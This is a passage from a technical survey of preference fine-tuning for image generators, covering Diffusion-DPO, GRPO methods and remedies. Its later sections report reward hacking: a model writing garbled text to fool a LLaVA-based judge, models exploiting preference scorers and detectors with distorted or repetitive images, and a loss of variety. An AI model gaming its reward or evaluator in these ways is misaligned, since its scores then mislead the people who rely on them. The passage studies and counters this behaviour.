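Two groups have tried to address the noise substitution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, run a deterministic sampler backwards from each finished image to recover an approximate path, and their training converged more than twice as fast. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, keep the added noise but change the target. They fine-tune one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then train the main model to match the first copy's predictions and avoid the second's.

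### How the loss can fall while the model gets worse

The loss depends only on the gap between two changes in error, so it can fall even when both errors rise. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on each image of a pair. After some training, the error is 0.105 on the preferred image and 0.130 on the rejected image. Then $\Delta(x_w)$ is −0.005 and $\Delta(x_l)$ is −0.030, so the margin is +0.025. If $\beta T\lambda(t)$ is 40, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model now denoises the preferred image worse. A model that cut the error on the preferred image to 0.095 and kept the error on the rejected image at 0.100 would have a margin of only 0.005 and a loss of 0.60. Raising the error on the rejected image is also easier than lowering the error on the preferred image, because errors have no upper limit but cannot fall below zero.

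*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a larger release of the dataset. The margin widened as intended, but both errors rose. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts, and their PickScore and HPS v2 scores levelled off or fell after an early rise. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same failure in a Diffusion-DPO baseline retrained in rounds. Capping the rejected sample's contribution to the loss was one of several changes that together made training much more stable.

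Two toy experiments show that Diffusion-DPO can move a model's outputs away from the intended distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then fine-tuned it on pairs in which the point from the right half was always preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the points to the right, but many of them left the circle. Realistic images likewise occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the loss does not distinguish moves within that part from moves out of it. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used eight clusters of points in a plane and labelled half of them as preferred. Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and with long training the model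 overfitted and lost variety. Neither experiment shows how much of the damage to real images comes from such drift.

### Repairs to the loss

Fu and colleagues limit the push on the rejected image. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images. Two images made from the same prompt often have much in common, so these gradients can point in similar directions, and an update that raises one error then raises the other too. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the rejected image's gradient, a small update does not raise the preferred image's error as long as

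$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive. If the dot product is twice $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, for instance, the rejected image may have at most half its normal weight. The method estimates this limit from gradients at the network's output, which adds almost nothing to the cost, and includes a safety margin because the estimate is rough. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, five automatic scorers on average favoured the repaired model's images over plain Diffusion-DPO's in 67.9% of comparisons.

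Wang and colleagues penalise errors more heavily in directions where a small change to the noisy image sharply changes the reference model's prediction, since those directions tend to lead away from realistic images. Jiang and colleagues instead adjust the base model's prediction at each denoising step. They subtract it from a DPO model's prediction, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the base prediction. The DPO model then needs only a short training run, which leaves less time for overfitting. Their images had higher scores, a lower FID and more variety than those from Diffusion-DPO.

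Diffusion-DPO also applies each human choice equally to the whole image and all noise levels, even when one image won because of a single detail. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest, where the winning image may simply have the more legible number. They add the same noise to both images, find where the reference model's errors differ, and give those places more weight, especially where the model's attention links them to words in the prompt. In a blind study with the larger model SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence than most of these fixes have, since the others were tested largely with automatic scorers.

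The choice of pairs also matters. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on pairs with the largest differences in a reward model's score gave faster learning and a better final model than training on pairs with the smallest. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small differences in PickScore. They selected less than 0.5% of the data for large differences, clear and harmless prompts, and variety. Human annotators preferred the resulting SDXL model 17% more than one trained on the full dataset. However, selecting pairs this way requires a scoring model, which direct fine-tuning on pairs was designed to avoid.

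Diffusion-KTO learns from individual images labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. D3PO, like Diffusion-DPO, adapts the DPO loss to diffusion models and learns from human feedback without a reward model.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

A simpler way to use the pairs is to train only on the preferred images, with the ordinary denoising loss. Kang and colleagues included this supervised baseline in their tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. They note that earlier studies trained their supervised baselines on both preferred and rejected images, which makes for a weaker baseline.

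Their own version of DPO replaces the reference model with the current model every 32 to 128 updates, until the reference has moved a set distance from the original. It also gives more weight to the noisiest steps, where the implicit reward is small. The table shows the percentage of Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts on which each scorer rated the tuned model's image above the original model's.

| Scorer | Diffusion-DPO | Supervised, preferred images only | Modified DPO |
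|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 80.4 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| HPS v2 | 72.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| CLIP | 61.0 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 64.4 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageReward | 69.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Average | 69.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 |

In these comparisons, which used scoring models and no human judges, plain Diffusion-DPO does clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images. The modified version's two-point lead over supervised fine-tuning depends on PickScore, which was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. Without PickScore, supervised fine-tuning averages 76.0% and the modified version 76.1%. On PartiPrompts, a separate set of prompts, the modified version leads on all five scorers, so its advantage isn't only an effect of PickScore.

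The reference updates alone raised the average from 69.4% to 76.8%, which accounts for most of the improvement. Cutting $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000, which also lets the model move further from where it started, left the average almost unchanged. A learning rate five times as high reduced the average to 24.4%.

Kang and colleagues also used the implicit reward to score 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. The publicly released Diffusion-DPO model gave the preferred image the higher reward 48.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and their modified model did so 60.1% of the time. The released model's images score better than the original's, but the released model has hardly learned to tell preferred images from rejected ones, which is what the loss trains it to do.

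Supervised fine-tuning does less well on a stronger model. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score from −0.05 to 0.66, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.17. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02. This is likely because the preferred images in the dataset are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's but not better than SDXL's. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates those images, so it cannot do much better than them, but Diffusion-DPO can learn what to improve even by comparing two mediocre images. Much of the gain on older models therefore probably comes from copying better pictures, and the comparisons matter more as the model approaches the quality of its data.

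### Offline pairs and online reinforcement learning

Diffusion-DPO is an offline method, so it learns from images collected before training. GRPO is online, so the model makes new images throughout training and learns from their scores. Diffusion-DPO needs much less computation for each update. For one pair, two models each make a noise prediction for both images, which is four predictions in total. For one prompt, Flow-GRPO makes 24 images in 10 steps each, or 240 predictions, and scores them all before it can update the model. Offline training can still take a lot of compute and labor. Yang and colleagues estimate that training SDXL on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 takes thousands of GPU hours, and people must label the pairs first.

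*Lens* (2026), a report on a new image model, describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable compared with online training. But offline training limits exploration, because the model gets no feedback on its own new mistakes and cannot discover a kind of image that is missing from the data. Kang and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO often changed the original model's images only slightly. Online training can reinforce a rare success as soon as it appears, but it depends on a scorer throughout, even for images unlike any the scorer was trained on. Offline training does not need a scorer during the updates, though researchers still use the same scorers to choose checkpoints and compare methods.

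Offline and online training overlap, since a developer can generate new pairs with the current model, have people label them, and run DPO again. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats DPO and GRPO as the offline and online forms of one family of methods.

### What developers of released models use

Two technical reports from 2025 put DPO first and online training second. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers began with supervised fine-tuning on clear, detailed, realistic images, then ran DPO on a relatively large scale, and finished with a small amount of GRPO, following Flow-GRPO. For the DPO data, the model made several images for each prompt, and annotators picked the best and the worst. Where a reference image existed, it could serve as the preferred image, with the worst generated image as the rejected one. Qwen-Image uses flow matching,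 so its DPO loss compares errors in predicting velocity rather than noise. The developers used DPO for the larger stage because it takes little enough compute to scale up, and kept GRPO for finer adjustments. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 87% to 91% after the reinforcement learning stage, which includes both methods, so the figure doesn't separate their effects.

The Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team (2025), in *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*, used DPO to reduce artifacts and distortions, then trained the model online with MixGRPO, a variant of GRPO, and finished with two more reward-based methods. In both pipelines, DPO first targets faults that people can easily point out when comparing two images, and a scorer then guides later refinements.

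Newer reports give online training a larger role. *Lens* uses reinforcement learning with explicit written criteria. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline without a DPO stage. Xu, Gao and colleagues train one model to generate images and another to edit them, both with GRPO and several reward models, then train a single model to reproduce the behaviour of both. In text-to-image generation, the final model's Elo rating, a measure based on head-to-head votes, was 78 points higher than the earlier version's. That gap corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two.

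The Qwen team also compared a reward model trained on pairs of images with one trained on ratings of single images on a five-point scale. Image models trained against the second reward model made better-looking pictures with fewer artifacts, so the team used ratings for all its reward models of this type. The team believes this is because a rating records how good an image is, whereas a pair records only which of two is better. Its evidence is a set of example images. The two groups of annotators also followed different instructions, so the form of the labels may not be the only cause.

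## How models raise their scores while images get worse

Fine-tuning against a score helps only as long as a higher score means a better picture. Black and colleagues published two cases from their DDPO experiments in which the score kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. In one, the reward was the size of the compressed image file. The model first added fine noise and sharp edges to its animals, and with more training the animals disappeared, leaving only noise. In the other, each prompt asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward depended on LLaVA's description of the picture. The model learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals, as in one image with the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

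Pure noise does make a large file, so the file-size reward was accurate, but it left out everything else that matters in a picture. The turtle picture fooled the judge. Researchers call both cases reward hacking, in which the model raises its score through a flaw in the reward, without the intended improvement. Over-optimization is training past the point at which a higher score still means a better image. Black and colleagues connect their cases to a 2022 study of over-optimization in language models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As Black and colleagues describe it, a model can reach a high score while moving too far from its original behaviour to be useful.

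### What different rewards do to the images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the damage from several rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds images token by token instead of by diffusion. One version was trained on HPS v2, one on the object detector Grounding DINO, one on a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and one on HPS v2 and the detector together. They tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps, including PickScore, DeQA, which measures technical faults such as blur, and the score from an aesthetic predictor.

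Training on each reward mostly raised the scores that resembled it. Training on HPS v2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects, and that run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching judge had the opposite effect, lowering the scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical quality. Training on HPS v2 also produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or the judge produced bare scenes with the named object in the middle. Every reward led to some distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

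To find out why no reward prevented these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible defects. The table shows how often each scorer scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half in the last column. ArtifactReward is the researchers' own defect detector.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy (%) |
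|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

With 202 pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. HPS v2's accuracy here was therefore indistinguishable from chance, although it reaches 83.3% on its own test pairs. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, so training a model to raise its score may encourage defects. The detector gave both images the same score in most pairs, so it does little to discourage defects that leave the object recognisable.

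To compute ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They used a program to rewrite the question repeatedly until it worked well on about 200 labelled images, and did not retrain the model. They don't report whether these images were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too high.

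HPS v2's effect on overall quality depended on the model's size. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the images, training with HPS v2 raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.278 to 0.359 but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 0.469 to 0.451. The larger model's aesthetic mark rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while its realism mark fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised its realism mark to 0.66 and its overall score to 0.488, but lowered its aesthetic mark to 0.58. The gains in realism are large, but no people judged the images.

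### The same faults in diffusion and flow models

Experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest that these patterns do not depend on Janus-Pro's design. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that training on GenEval's object checks alone simplified or removed backgrounds, while training on preference scorers led to a few recurring styles and colours.

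*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline in image quality in Flow-GRPO runs without a KL penalty. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 94%, but average scores fell from 0.293 to 0.236 on HPS v2 and from 1.06 to 0.85 on ImageReward. When the model was rewarded for accurate lettering, the text covered more and more of the picture as training went on, and GenEval accuracy dropped to 52%. The damage affected the whole denoising process. In the noisiest steps, the model settled early on a simple layout with only the main objects, and in the last steps it failed to remove all the noise. When FLUX was trained with a similar method, DanceGRPO, its images developed horizontal and vertical stripes.

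### The dispute over the KL penalty

The standard defence is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model. Researchers disagree about whether it does more than slow training down.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty in DPOK by training models on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" with and without it. With the penalty, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. Without it, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This evidence is narrow because it comes from one prompt and 50 images per model.

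Black and colleagues then ran DDPO without a KL penalty on four of DPOK's prompts and beat DPOK's published scores on all of them. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods differed in other settings and DDPO trained one model for all four prompts, while DPOK trained one for each. On "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score of DDPO's images began to fall within 25,000 scored images, while the model was being trained on rewards from ImageReward. Black and colleagues call this significant over-optimization, but not severe. They also cite evidence from Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty may be equivalent to early stopping. If so, a model with the penalty passes through the same stages more slowly, and stopping an unpenalised run sooner would give equally good images.

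Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Flow-GRPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, and measured image quality on a separate set of varied prompts.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
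| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval and text accuracy, the penalised models learned the task about as well as the unpenalised ones and kept most of their original image quality, but they needed longer training. If the penalty only worked like early stopping, models with equal task scores should be equally damaged. Liang and colleagues report this result, with similar hacking at similar rewards whether or not they used the penalty. However, they judged this by looking at the images and give no measurements, so Flow-GRPO's figures are stronger evidence. Those figures are not decisive, because GenEval accuracy can hardly rise beyond 95%. An unpenalised model can reach that level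 and keep drifting while its score stays almost the same, so two runs with equal scores may be at different stages. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, which Liu and colleagues tuned for each task to keep the divergence small.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula behind DPO to explain how a model trained with the penalty can still exploit a flawed score. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an image by a factor that grows with the score, so an undeserved point raises the image's probability as much as a deserved one. A stronger penalty shrinks both effects equally. However, an image that the reference model almost never makes, such as pure noise, needs an enormous score advantage to become common. The penalty is therefore better at preventing bizarre images than at correcting a scorer's bias toward saturated colours, which the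 reference model already produces fairly often.

### Loss of variety

In the PickScore runs, training without the penalty did not lower measured quality, but the model produced nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise. Liu and colleagues treat this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking. The penalty prevented it and lowered the average PickScore by only 0.1.

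Losing variety is harmful even when every picture looks good. Someone who dislikes the first image gets much the same one on the next try, and people with less common tastes may get nothing they like. The reward doesn't prevent this because it is calculated for each image separately. Twenty-four copies of a picture get the same average reward as 24 different pictures with the same score. Without a penalty, a model can get the highest possible average reward by making only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

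He and colleagues showed the difficulty in a toy experiment with clusters of points, several of which had a high reward. DDPO failed to raise the reward when the KL penalty was strong, and lost many of the high-reward clusters when the penalty was weak.

In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu, He and Li describe several attempts to reward variety directly. DiverseGRPO groups similar images for each prompt into clusters and gives each image a bonus inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. If one cluster has 20 images and another has four, each image in the smaller cluster gets five times the bonus of each image in the larger one. The method raised the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct images a set effectively contains, by 13% to 18% with no loss of quality. DRIFT, which among other changes varies the prompts slightly during training, increased variety by 9% to 43% at equal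 alignment. DisCo penalises similar faces in pictures of several people, where models often repeat a face. It reached 98.6% on a measure of unique faces, compared with less than 50% for the baseline. These figures measure each method's gain over its baseline, not how much variety was lost through preference training.

### Why similar scorers miss the damage

Researchers often check for reward hacking with scorers they did not use in training. This works when those scorers measure different qualities from the reward. HPS v2 and ImageReward both showed the damage from GenEval training because they measure much that GenEval's object detector does not.

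Checking the images with other scorers fails when the reward is a preference scorer too. In Wang and colleagues' baseline run, training on PickScore raised the average HPS v2 score from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.46. Yet faces were nearly identical across different starting noises, and bodies had distorted proportions. Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a penalty also improved on every quality measure while the variety of its images collapsed. It even scored higher on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor than the run that kept its variety.

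These scorers were trained on similar human choices, so they favor similar images and miss similar flaws. Liu and colleagues suspect such an overlap in their own results. Hong and colleagues' pairs show that several scorers are also poor at detecting distorted objects, and adding more of them to an evaluation does little to help. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect repetition across images, whatever its training data. Detecting it requires measuring the whole set or showing people several images for each prompt. Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of images for their method, but only for the GenEval and text tasks, not for PickScore, where the automatic scores were least informative.

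### Other remedies

Work on other remedies continues. *PAST* (2026), which adds rewards for intermediate denoising steps, still describes reward hacking as unresolved.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, as Black and colleagues did for their example images. This depends on someone noticing the decline, and the model misses whatever it would have learned later. Liang and colleagues found that reward hacking can begin very early with rule-based rewards, so there may be no checkpoint where the model has learned the new skill and its images are still undamaged.

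Combining rewards makes it harder for a model to raise its total score by sacrificing one quality for another. When Liang and colleagues added a preference score to GenEval, the backgrounds became richer again. The model could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so they also recommend early stopping. Combining rewards also slows progress on each goal. With their method, accuracy reached 98% after training on GenEval alone, but 92% after the same number of rounds on GenEval, CLIP and HPS v2.1 together. In Hong and colleagues' tests, adding the detector to HPS v2 gave steadier gains but left the colours oversaturated.

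GRPO-Guard repairs the clipping rule, which is supposed to drop a denoising step from an update once its importance weight has moved too far from 1. If training has shifted the mean of a step by $\Delta\mu$ and the sampler drew noise $\epsilon$, the logarithm of the weight $w$ is

$$\log w = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

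The second term averages to zero, but the first is never positive, so most weights are below 1. As a result, the upper limit, which is meant to restrain updates toward high-scoring images, has almost no effect. In Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, it never removed a step. GRPO-Guard removes the first term, rescales the second so that one limit suits all steps, and evens out how much each step influences the update.

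Wang and colleagues averaged three preference scores and set the original model's average to 1. After GenEval training, Flow-GRPO scored 0.84 and GRPO-Guard scored 0.89. After text training, they scored 0.88 and 0.99, with almost the same accuracy on the task. GRPO-Guard prevented most of the measured loss in quality from text training but less than a third of the loss from GenEval training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct flaws in the reward. They also found that the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO, one of the faster training methods, made quality decline sooner.

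GARDO applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. Each image gets a doubt score, which is the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but 40% and 50% on the other two scorers gets a doubt score of 0.50. He and colleagues found that penalising the roughly 10% of images with the highest doubt scores was enough to prevent reward hacking. GARDO also updates the reference model periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. But ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor chose the clean image only 68% and 42% of the time in Hong and colleagues' test, so defects they also miss could escape the penalty.

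Data-regularized training, another method in Liu, He and Li's survey, changes which images the KL penalty averages over. The usual penalty averages over images the trained model makes, so it stays small even when the model drops whole kinds of image. A model that stops making half of the reference model's images, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. The data-regularized version averages over images in a dataset instead, so the penalty becomes very large if the model can no longer produce some of them. This resembles the ordinary training on captioned images that ReFL mixes in between its updates.

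When GRPO divides by a group's standard deviation, it can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) traces reward hacking partly to this effect and argues that removing the division is not enough, because GRPO still cannot separate useful differences from noise. Pref-GRPO addresses the problem with pairwise rewards, using a model that compares two images directly. He and colleagues point out that this works only for preference rewards and takes much more computation. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 images requires 276 judgments instead of 24 scores.
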